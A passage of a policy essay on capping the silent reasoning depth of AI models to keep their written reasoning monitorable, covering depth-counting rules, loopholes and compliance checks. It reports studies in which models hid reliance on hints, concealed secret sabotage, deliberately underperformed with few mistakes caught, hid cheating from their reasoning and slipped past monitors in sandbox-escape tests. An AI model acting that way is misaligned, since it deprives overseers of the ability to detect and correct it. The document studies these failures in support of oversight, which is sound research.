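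Working out these bounds by hand takes hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that computes them from a model's code in seconds. The program misses some shortcuts, and its figures are about 28% too high. It gives 14,856 for the largest Gemma 3 model. Under a legal cap of 12,000, that model would fail the automatic check but pass the calculation by hand. An upper bound can prove only that a model complies with a cap, so a law would have to say who does the hand calculation when the program's figure is above the cap.

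The program needs only the architecture, so a developer can run it before training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. They got a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model that uses a similar number of parameters per token, and concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. The evidence is weak because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and was measured with a text of 512 tokens, while the Gemma model had 48 layers and was measured with a text of 128,000.

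### A worked example in layers

Counting layers instead of gates makes designs easier to compare. The table lists a 60-layer transformer and variants of it that carry information forward in different ways.

| Design | Longest path without readable text, in layers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, however much it writes | 60 |
| Middle 20 layers run four times per token | 20 + 80 + 20 = 120 |
| Each layer carries a state to the same layer at the next token, for 1,000 tokens | about 60 + 1,000 = 1,060 |
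| Final state returns to the first layer, for 1,000 steps | 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 |

The third row is a traditional recurrent network. A path through it can go up to the next layer or across to the next token, but never back down, so the two numbers add instead of multiplying. Some recurrent models are shallower still. Mamba, a well-known example, usually passes its state along one token at a time, but Redwood Research points out that an equivalent calculation can do most of this work in parallel. Since the definition uses the shallowest circuit, Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. A ban on recurrence would have treated Mamba the same as the model in the last row.

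A looped model can also move from the second row to the last without adding any loops. Looped transformers normally store separate keys and values for each loop, but Redwood Research notes that one published variant lets different loops share them. If the first loop can read what the fourth loop stored for the previous token, the path grows by three passes through the 20-layer block, or about 60 layers, with every token. After 1,000 tokens, it reaches about 60,000 layers. Neither a cap on loops nor a cap on depth per token would prevent this growth. Pachocki did not specify whether the comparison of Astra with GPT-4 covered a single token or a whole answer.

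### Deciding what counts as readable

If people could read the internal state in the last row of the table, the depth of that design would fall from 60,000 to 60. Whether internal states count as readable can also change the scores of real models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives one model a depth 1.1 times that of its conventional counterpart if its intermediate states count as readable, and 28.6 times if they don't.

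Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. Researchers can test whether the contents of a point are enough to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or they can look at what the developer trained that point to do. Testing requires a finished model. Redwood Research relied on the training plan for its own version, NLS depth, so that a developer could work out the answer in advance. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

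- Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, which may include code, images or audio as well as prose.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, apart from a few with a fixed purpose, such as marking the end of a text.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats those tokens as some other type of data.

Redwood Research's fourth condition, which it thinks the others already imply, is that developers must not pass gradients back through the point during training. A gradient indicates how to adjust each number to improve the final result. In ordinary training, gradients from later passes stop at the token, because a token is either chosen or not. If gradients flowed through the point, training would adjust its contents to suit the next layers, whether or not people could still understand them.

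NLS depth also has its own rules for circuits. A gate may compute any function that takes two 32-bit numbers and returns one, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. The circuit must reproduce the model's behaviour except for minor differences such as rounding, so a developer could not train a shallow imitation that did equally well on benchmarks and report the imitation's depth.

Under these rules, the smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of at most 1,954. Its 22 layers that look back over the last 512 tokens have a depth of 73 each, and its 4 layers that look back over the whole text have a depth of 79 each. Producing a token adds 32, which gives (22 × 73) + (4 × 79) + 32 = 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound was higher, at 4,490, because their gates can do less. Gemma uses 16-bit numbers, so Redwood Research can pack two of them into each 32-bit value, and one gate can combine a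 multiplication with the addition that follows. Adding up 1,152 weighted inputs then takes 10 gates in a row instead of 12. Redwood Research also lets some operations run in parallel.

The bound fell by more than half, though the model did not change. Under a cap of 3,000, the model would comply by Redwood Research's calculation but appear to break the rule by Brown-Cohen and colleagues'. A legislator who used a number from either paper would also have to adopt its counting rules. Reporting depth as a ratio to the depth of an open model would avoid much of this problem.

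For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximation

NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, *S* is the length of the text, and each logarithm is rounded up. For a model with 60 layers, a *d* of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling *d* adds only 240, whereas doubling the number of layers adds 5,160. A developer could keep making ordinary models larger under a cap, mainly by making them wider.

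Developers have added depth slowly. Redwood Research finds that depth in open-weight models rises with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. Standard scaling advice is to increase that number with the square root of training compute, which makes depth rise with the eighth root of compute. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and the eighth root of 5 is 1.22. If these trends continue, ordinary models will get about 22% deeper each year and double in depth in about three and a half years.

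### How the two definitions classify new designs

COCONUT, a research design from Meta, reasons by feeding its final internal state back into its first layer in place of a token. Under NLS depth, each step adds the depth of a whole pass because the state is not a token with a meaning from pretraining, so 1,000 steps make the model 1,000 times as deep. The full-bandwidth transformer gets much the same result, even though it produces an ordinary token at every step. Those tokens may well count as readable, but the longest path runs through the internal state instead.

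The definitions differ on token superposition, in which a model passes on a blend of possible next tokens instead of choosing one. If it gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the next step receives 0.6 times the numbers for "cat" plus 0.4 times those for "dog". Brown-Cohen and colleagues count such blends as readable, because they consist of ordinary tokens and the model hasn't been trained in a way that would change their meaning. They also cite evidence that only a few lines of reasoning matter in practice. Redwood Research counts the blends as unreadable, because they did not appear in pretraining and nothing in ordinary language corresponds to them. For the 60-layer model over 1,000 steps, the depth is 60 if the blends count as readable and 60,000 if they don't.

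Redwood Research's answer seems safer for a legal rule, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on training staying the same. A developer that found blends useful would have good reason to train its models to use them better.

Another technique, abstract chain of thought, gives a model a set of new tokens and lets it learn its own uses for them. NLS depth counts these tokens as unreadable. Redwood Research also considered a simpler rule that would accept any point through which the model could pass only a small amount of information. Applying that rule would take little judgement about training, and it would still rule out COCONUT, but it would allow a model to reason in invented tokens. Redwood Research thinks this might be good enough in practice, since designs like COCONUT may become useful long before invented tokens do.

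Some text diffusion models have low depth but may be hard to follow. Such a model drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it repeatedly. If only text passes from one draft to the next, neither definition counts the extra drafts as depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next reads "The answer is 7." A reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why. Redwood Research suspects that these models will be harder to follow than ordinary ones, and has considered limiting how much text a model may produce in one pass.

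### Gaps in the definition

A developer could try to satisfy a depth limit by turning a model's internal states into text and back. Interpretability researchers have built tools that do this, called natural language autoencoders, which describe an internal state in words and then reconstruct it from the description. A model that did this between passes would appear to reason in text. But if the words allowed a near-perfect reconstruction, they would work as a code for the internal state, whatever they seemed to mean. The third condition of NLS depth excludes this, because the developer has trained the tokens to represent another type of data. To apply that condition, an inspector would need training records as well as the architecture and output samples.

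Distillation leaves a larger gap, because a shallow model's depth stays low even when it learns from the output of a deep model that reasons in latent states. NLS depth even allows for text from other models that has become hard to understand. Redwood Research warns that the shallow model might acquire abilities it would not have developed on its own, or while people were monitoring it, and asks companies to disclose when they use deep models as teachers. If a cap applied only to released models, a company could keep a deep model for internal use and sell shallow copies of it. To prevent that, the cap would have to cover the teacher too.

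Both definitions include latent memory. If the 60-layer model saved its final state each day and loaded it into its first layers the next, the path would be 21,900 layers long after a year. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that no limit based on layers and text length can bound the depth of such a model, because every save adds depth. A regulator could count the saves, but the researchers expect the resulting bound to be too high to reassure anyone. Redwood Research suggests that a more lenient definition might exempt loops that take a day or a week per step, since fast loops are more worrying.

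Depth is a less useful measure when agents share stored keys and values, because sharing adds few steps. Suppose each of a thousand agents performs 10¹⁸ operations between readable messages. If they all share keys and values instead, they form a single system with 10²¹ operations that people can't follow, though its depth may have barely changed. Redwood Research proposes tracking this total in addition to depth, not as a replacement, because ordinary models already do a lot of unreadable work in parallel and the total rises quickly as they grow.

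Models that learn while in use create a timing problem. Redwood Research counts changes a model makes to its weights during a task, but not training between tasks, which it regards as a separate process. An agent that works for months may have no obvious point where one task ends and another begins. If its developer treated each day as a new task and updated the weights every night, the updates would probably not count. A legal definition would need to specify what counts as a task or set a time limit.

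Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative without adding depth. Drori and colleagues found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that this can happen even when developers reward only the final output. NLS depth is defined to exclude these changes because nobody can predict them reliably from a training plan. Redwood Research considered also requiring the reasoning to remain legible, but decided against it partly because this would encourage developers to train for tidy text. The Frontier Model Forum also warns against such training.

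The measure can also make a harmless design look dangerous. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each of which twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. The procedure uses no learned weights and far too few numbers to work out a plan. Redwood Research accepts that counting it is a flaw in the definition. Redwood thinks a company could justify an exception by disclosing little more than how many operations and learned weights such a procedure uses.

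Kimi-K3, another open-weight model, is harder to judge. Its unusual depth comes from a form of attention that carries a state between tokens. Redwood Research finds this somewhat concerning, but less so than if the developer had reached the same depth by stacking layers. A regulator that relied on the depth number alone could not tell the two cases apart.

### Where to set a limit, and who would update it

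Proposed limits vary widely. In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, Fabien Roger proposed a definition for use in forecasting. A model would count as relying on text if it could perform at most 100,000 serial operations without passing through text, counting only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications. At four of these per layer, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that size could make about 250 passes without producing text. The 60-layer model could feed its internal state back for more than 400 steps. As a regulation, this definition would permit much of what supporters of a limit want to prevent.

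Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, thinks a useful limit would have to be "very low". After asking experts on circuit complexity about looped transformers, he came to believe that a depth in the hundreds, which the essay takes to mean hundreds of layers, would be "a fake bound". If Irving is right, a cap set a little above the depth of present models would not prove that a model was unable to plan silently. It could still stop silent reasoning from growing much faster than it does now, but that is a more modest goal, and its value depends on how closely depth is related to monitorability.

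Present models are the most practical starting point for setting a cap. Redwood Research gives a maximum of 17,000 for open-weight models, and the maximum for closed ones is probably no more than twice that, so a cap of 40,000 would leave some room above every ordinary model in use. A full-bandwidth model with a depth of 5,160 per pass would exceed that cap at the eighth token. Doubling the cap to 80,000 would only delay this to the sixteenth token, so the exact number matters little for designs that carry a state from token to token.

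For looped models it matters a great deal. A model with the same depth per pass could run all its layers seven times, but not eight, and stay under 40,000, and there is no reason to think the eighth loop is especially dangerous. In the essay on Astra, the author guesses that the model uses three or four loops. He or she doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough for a model to devise a reliable way of deceiving its overseers, but thinks 10 or 20 times might be. That is one informed guess, and a regulator would want much better evidence before choosing between a cap that allows three loops and one that allows seven.

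The law would also have to specify which loop setting counts, because operators can add loops to some models after training, including models larger than Liu's tiny puzzle-solver. The essay on Astra describes Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that its developers trained with an average of 32 loops and could run with 64.

Redwood Research considers the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure, but would also like to know the greatest depth at which a model still performs well. A cap on depth in use would be easy to state, but once a developer had released a model's weights, anyone running it could exceed the cap by adding loops. A cap on the greatest workable depth would be harder to get around, but finding that depth would require testing the trained model, so the developer could not be sure before training that the model would comply.

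Any fixed cap would also need revision. If ordinary models get 22% deeper each year, the depth of the deepest will grow from 17,000 to 40,000 in a little over four years. A regulator could raise the cap at the same rate, but should not tie it to the deepest models on the market, because each developer that added loops would then raise the limit for everyone else.

Legislators could define the limit's purpose and the models it covers, and leave the number and the counting rules to an agency. The EU's AI Act, as published in July 2024, similarly lets the Commission amend the compute threshold without a new law.

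A depth limit would give the agency more to decide than a compute threshold does. Each time developers invented a new kind of intermediate state, the agency would have to rule on whether people could read it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such decisions to involve "significant judgment calls". Because NLS depth does not depend on test results, the agency could rule before training, much as tax authorities rule in advance on planned transactions. A developer with a new form of token superposition, for example, would find out whether it was allowed before paying for a large training run. The agency could publish its reasons without the trade secrets, so other developers would know how it was likely to treat similar designs.

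## Does architecture decide how readable a model's reasoning is?

A depth limit is worth this much administrative work only if depth strongly affects how well people can monitor a model. The evidence comes from experiments on small open-weight models and from one frontier model, GPT-6 Astra. The experiments can isolate the effect of architecture, but they use models far weaker than the ones regulators worry about. Astra is one of those models, but OpenAI changed several things at once when it built Astra and has said little about the design.

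### Adding loops to the same model

Researchers can isolate the effect of a model's depth by changing only how many times it loops through its layers. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) did this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* with Ouro, a family of open-weight reasoning models from ByteDance. They tested two models, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, that normally run their layers four times per token, and also ran them six and eight times. The larger model has 48 layers, so it went from 192 layer steps per token to as many as 384.

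They chose eight tasks. In five of them, the model got a question together with a user's guess at the answer, which was always correct. In the other three, it got an extra condition to take into account. A second model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it showed that the first model had relied on what it was given. The score is roughly the share of such reliance that the reader recognised. In the stress tests, the prompt also told the model to hide this reliance. Under one such instruction, the smaller model's scores fell sharply on three tasks:

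| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The larger model's scores fell on the same three tasks, while the other five showed little change in either model.

In that stress test, the smaller model's average success rate was 66.7% with four loops and 67.2% with eight, and its average output grew from 3,745 tokens to 4,177. The extra loops therefore did not lower the scores by making the model worse at the tasks or by shortening its chains of thought. A plausible remaining explanation is that the extra silent computation helped the model keep the guess out of its text. Supporters of an architectural limit would predict this effect, but five of the eight tasks did not support their view.

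A comparison between different models suggested that looping does less harm. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, runs its 22 layers twice. It averaged 78.8% under the same stress test, while six conventional models of similar size or depth scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. Without any instruction to hide things, it scored 81.4%, higher than all six. Wang and colleagues give this comparison less weight because the models differ in training as well as architecture. The two results are compatible, since a second loop might do little harm while going from four loops to eight does a lot. Wang and colleagues also cite a September 2026 post by Kuhn and two co-authors, who found that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

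It is hard to know how much of this applies to frontier systems. Wang and colleagues left out agent and coding tasks, where a frontier model could do the most damage, because current open-weight looped models can't manage them. A much larger model might also learn to use extra loops in ways a model of Ouro's size can't.

### Reading a model's latent states

Ouro still writes out its reasoning, however many loops it runs. Some experimental models instead pass a few internal (or "latent") states from step to step and write only the answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared the two approaches using versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. One version wrote out its reasoning, and two others reasoned in latent states, using methods called CODI and SIM-CoT. CODI trains a model so that its internal state just before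 the answer matches the one it would have after written reasoning. SIM-CoT also trains each latent state to correspond to one written step.

Here too the prompt sometimes contained the correct answer as a hint, and the monitor had to detect when the model had relied on it. The researchers also ran each question without the hint, so they could check whether the monitor was right. They had first fine-tuned the models so that every version used such hints often enough to study.

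Some monitors were language models that read the text the model produced. Others were probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal numbers. A score is the chance that the monitor rates a random case of reliance above a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. In each pair below, the first figure is for questions like those the monitor trained on, and the second is for different questions.

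| Model and monitor | Maths | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, text monitor | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.78, 0.53 |

The text monitor did well in maths because when a model relied on a hint, its written reasoning often contradicted its answer. A model might write 3 × 400 = 1,200 and 1,200 ÷ 30 = 40, then answer 60, the number in the hint. The answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of other cases. In everyday reasoning, a model can find plausible support for almost any answer, and it was much harder to tell from the text whether the model had relied on the hint.

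Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task, and on access to a model's internals, than on whether the reasoning is latent. The first figure in each pair supports this conclusion, but the second fits it less well. On unfamiliar everyday questions, the probes lost much more accuracy with the latent models than with the model that wrote out its reasoning, and the SIM-CoT probe did little better than guessing. The second figures matter more for oversight, because real misbehaviour may not resemble the examples a monitor was trained on.

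The probes also needed labelled examples of the behaviour they were meant to detect. A general-purpose language model not trained on such examples scored 0.87 on the second maths set from the written reasoning alone, but only 0.62 on the second set of everyday questions. These latent states were probably easier to read than most, because training had tied them to written reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether they would stay readable under reinforcement learning.

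Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, is much larger, with 26 billion parameters. It revises each draft in up to 48 steps, and each step passes the draft and a set of internal states to the next. If people can't read those states, its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the conventional model that Google adapted to make it. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so in practice the ratio is about a third of that.

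*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, by Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, examines the states, each of which is a blend of possible tokens. When the researchers removed every token to which the model gave a probability below 3%, the model did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests. They then looked at the remaining tokens on 800 user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched the final token in that position or a nearby one, or were close in meaning to one of those. This supports Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who count such blends as readable, against Redwood Research, which doesn't. If the states are readable, the depth ratio falls to 1.1.

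DiffusionGemma also did about as well as Gemma 4 on the tests from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought. One reason may be that it writes long answers in blocks and carries its reasoning from one block to the next in ordinary text.

The finished text can still leave out steps. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms, and then replaced it. An overseer would need the intermediate drafts to see how the model worked out the sequence.

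The researchers think DiffusionGemma keeps most of the benefits of written reasoning, but they warn against assuming that later latent models will too. One of DiffusionGemma's components pulls its internal states towards ordinary tokens, and a different design or a lot of reinforcement learning could make those states much more opaque. A depth figure based on the architecture alone would therefore have overstated the danger of this model, and the reassuring result may not hold if the training changes.

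### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a technique that gave it recurrent depth. Hashim quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler then made his remark about "redlines", and Pachocki gave his assurance that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

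OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes these comparisons with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Control over written reasoning, OpenAI's test | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control over written reasoning, UK AI Security Institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Maths time horizon without a chain of thought | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
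| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |

Testers measure control by giving a model a question and an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters. A model that can follow such instructions might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its text. Long chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. The figures in the table are for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

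The time horizon measures no-CoT capability. It is the length, in working time, of competition problems that a model solves half the time without writing anything first. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems, or similar ones, in training. The institute also had little time, did not test whether Astra got past monitors, and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

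OpenAI also ran its standard monitorability tests, which don't ask the model to hide anything. At most lengths, Astra's chains of thought gave a monitor less useful evidence than Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. Most, but not all, of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length. On some health questions, for instance, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning suggested that it had reached them independently.

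Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. In some tests, Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Monitors that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra, so this improvement did not make up for the loss.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may write out its reasoning, which are that it needs to and that it is inclined to. OpenAI says that Astra seems to have less of both the need and the inclination. Architecture most directly affects the need, while training can change the inclination in a model of any design.

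### How much of the decline came from the loops

OpenAI mostly connects the decline to growing capability. Its November 2026 study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The system card directly addresses architecture on only one point, where OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the increase in control over written reasoning. That statement does not cover what models can do without a chain of thought, which extra depth should affect most directly.

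Control was already growing quickly before Astra, the model that caused the alarm, which supports OpenAI on this question. GPT-5.5 Thinking, an older model, controlled 1.7% of its chains of thought of the same length. The odds of success rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol, then about eightfold from Sol to Astra. However, OpenAI also found that control increased along with capability without a chain of thought. If looping raised that capability, it may have indirectly raised control too.

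Critics have a stronger case on no-CoT capability, where the estimated time horizon rose more than eightfold between the two models, which they consider too much to attribute to ordinary progress. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but thinks greater depth could be a large part of it. Contamination might explain some of the jump, but even if it had doubled Astra's estimate, the true horizon would be about 15 minutes, still more than four times Sol's. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could also do much more without reasoning than earlier models, including on tasks that require an immediate number.

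Pachocki's figure doesn't resolve this, because it compares Astra with GPT-4, while the card compares it with Sol. Astra is at most twice as deep as Sol if Sol is as deep as GPT-4, but it could be four times as deep if Sol has only half GPT-4's depth. No one knows how the time horizon grows with depth, either. If the two were proportional, doubling the depth would raise Sol's 3.6 minutes to 7.2, and other causes would have to explain most of the increase. But a few extra steps might also let a model finish a large class of problems that it otherwise couldn't.

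The November study, co-written by OpenAI's Pachocki, lists both architecture and better pretraining among the causes of greater no-CoT capability. This brought OpenAI closer to its critics. draganover argues that the two effects add up, and that looping raises no-CoT capability beyond what lower perplexity would produce. The disagreement is now mostly about how much each contributed to Astra. The study also calls no-CoT capability and control over reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so.

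### What else makes reasoning harder to monitor

Training can make a model's reasoning much less readable without any change in architecture. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon about a small run in which training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating on the task became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without that pressure, the unmentioned share stayed about the same.

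Such pressure doesn't always have a visible effect. OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of thought of several earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, but found no clear loss of monitorability. It still expects that enough such pressure would reduce monitorability.

The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning is harder to predict. In earlier research, OpenAI found that larger open-weight models were somewhat better at controlling their reasoning, but that this control fell quickly with more post-training. Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, and was still looking for the cause when it released the model. A regulator who had relied on the earlier result would have expected training to reduce Astra's control over its reasoning.

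Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro may have even more control over its chain of thought than Astra. According to Cheng, it has more than any other current model, and nobody noticed at first because the benchmark did not exist when Gemini came out. Cheng is one forum user interpreting benchmark scores, so this claim deserves some caution. But the reports of looping were about Astra, and if Cheng is right, the model with the most control over its reasoning did not raise comparable alarm.

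Readable text also doesn't help if the monitor can't judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), three conventional models with 14 billion to 70 billion parameters looked for security flaws in code. A panel of three OpenAI models then judged each analysis. The panel saw the code, the written reasoning, the conclusion and the correct answer, but it recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

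In one case, a model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory, and the whole panel agreed. The claim was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the panel. Li and colleagues did not vary the architecture, but their result shows that keeping long reasoning in text is not enough to make it possible to monitor.

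For outside overseers, access to a model's reasoning may matter more than architecture or training. The UK AI Security Institute received summaries of Astra's reasoning instead of the full text when it used the service that ordinary users get. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of those summaries were missing. A model of any design would be hard to monitor under those conditions.

Training can also make models easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar's method repaired models whose reasoning had become less informative. They report that it also made the behaviour of undamaged models easier to predict on three benchmarks, both for monitors that read text and for probes. Monitorability can therefore rise or fall a good deal while the architecture stays the same.

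In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what they write. When told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. This is a reason to protect visible reasoning from every cause of decline, including architecture.

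### What a depth limit would have caught

The cap of 40,000 discussed earlier would probably have allowed Astra if it had been in force when OpenAI planned the model. The cap was based on Redwood Research's counting rules, under which Redwood puts the deepest open-weight model with an ordinary chain of thought at no more than 17,000. If GPT-4 was no deeper than that by the same rules, Pachocki's factor of two puts Astra at 34,000 at most, which is below the cap. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives a higher upper bound of 21,235 for one conventional Gemma 4 model, but it uses Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program, which counts differently and tends to overestimate.

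A cap that started at GPT-4's depth and rose with ordinary models would also have come close to allowing Astra. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about three and a half years before Astra, and depth growing at 22% a year doubles in almost exactly that time. By Pachocki's figure, then, Astra is no deeper than a conventional model would be if it had followed the trend since GPT-4. OpenAI might still have added several years' worth of depth in one generation, if its models in between had stayed shallow.

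A regulator could have stopped Astra only with a much lower cap or a ban on loops. OpenAI might then have trained a conventional model with the same data and methods. That model would presumably have had less no-CoT capability than Astra, but more than Sol if its pretraining was better. If OpenAI is right about what increased Astra's control over its written reasoning, the conventional model's control would have risen just as much.

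Tests caught the decline and showed where it mattered. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage in secret, monitors that read only its reasoning missed considerably more of it than they had with Sol. A sensitive monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught almost everything. OpenAI's working system did less well because it sometimes failed to give these cases the top priority, which alerts the security team.

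Another test gives some support to the idea behind a depth limit. OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve maths problems while it did a programming job, and chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions, and knew to look for unrelated maths, caught it every time. Astra's loops may have added some silent reasoning, but not enough to solve these problems without writing out the work. A carried state might have allowed that, because it removes the limit on silent reasoning.

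Failing a test on purpose takes far less thought. OpenAI told both models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes but nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's working monitor, which also had access to the models' actions, caught almost none from either model. Any model can pick a wrong option within a single forward pass, so even a strict depth limit would not force it to write down its reason for doing so.

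OpenAI released Astra despite the test results. It argued that Astra was less likely than Sol to misbehave, citing the fall in serious flags from 73 to 34. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of those simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which weakens the argument somewhat. But Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test. OpenAI also said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It gave no figure for the limit in the system card, but promised to share more about its approach in the following months.

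## Can compliance with an architecture rule be checked?

A promised limit, like OpenAI's on the decline of monitoring, means little to outsiders who can't tell whether the company has kept to it. Compliance with an architecture rule depends largely on facts about a model's code and training, but companies treat both as trade secrets. Delaney and colleagues outline verification measures for voluntary agreements, domestic law and treaties, and urge governments to build the infrastructure before they have such policies to enforce. Many methods work in more than one of these settings, but how much they prove depends on how far the inspector can trust the company or country being inspected.

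| Setting | What inspectors examine | Who inspects | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative developer | Design documents, code, staff accounts | An evaluator the company invites | Honest mistakes; models nobody thought to list |
| Reluctant developer under domestic law | The same, plus logs and run-time settings | A regulator or its auditor | A second version of a model; undeclared prototypes |
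| Rival states | Records of data-centre traffic | Each state, or a joint body | Undeclared data centres; military systems |

### A developer that wants to comply

An auditor with full access could check a depth cap fairly quickly by running Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program on the model's code. The auditor would also need the training records and the run-time settings, because both can affect the measured depth.

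Many companies will not want to show an outsider that much. Redwood Research would accept staff interviews and a whistleblower channel instead. METR used similar evidence in its 2025 review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic, drawing on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims, including those about models and how companies develop them.

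This approach works best when many people know the truth. Suppose 50 engineers know that a model breaks the rule, and each has a 5% chance of telling the evaluator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If only five know, the chance is 23%. In reality, colleagues influence one another, and staff who fear for their jobs may report nothing, however many of them know.

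Relying on interviews also limits what a thief could take from the evaluator. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held the designs of several rival companies would be a much more attractive target.

### Embedded assessors

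Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement in October that gives METR staff employee-like access to the company. Anthropic wants outsiders to examine information it won't publish, such as details of compute and training. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. These assessors would probably notice a loop or a carried state in a major model, since they can ask the people who built it.

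Outside reviewers who examine a model's architecture might not be able to tell anyone else what they find. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, including information about model architectures. METR may comment publicly on a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluator's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers would have needed to see it to form their own view.

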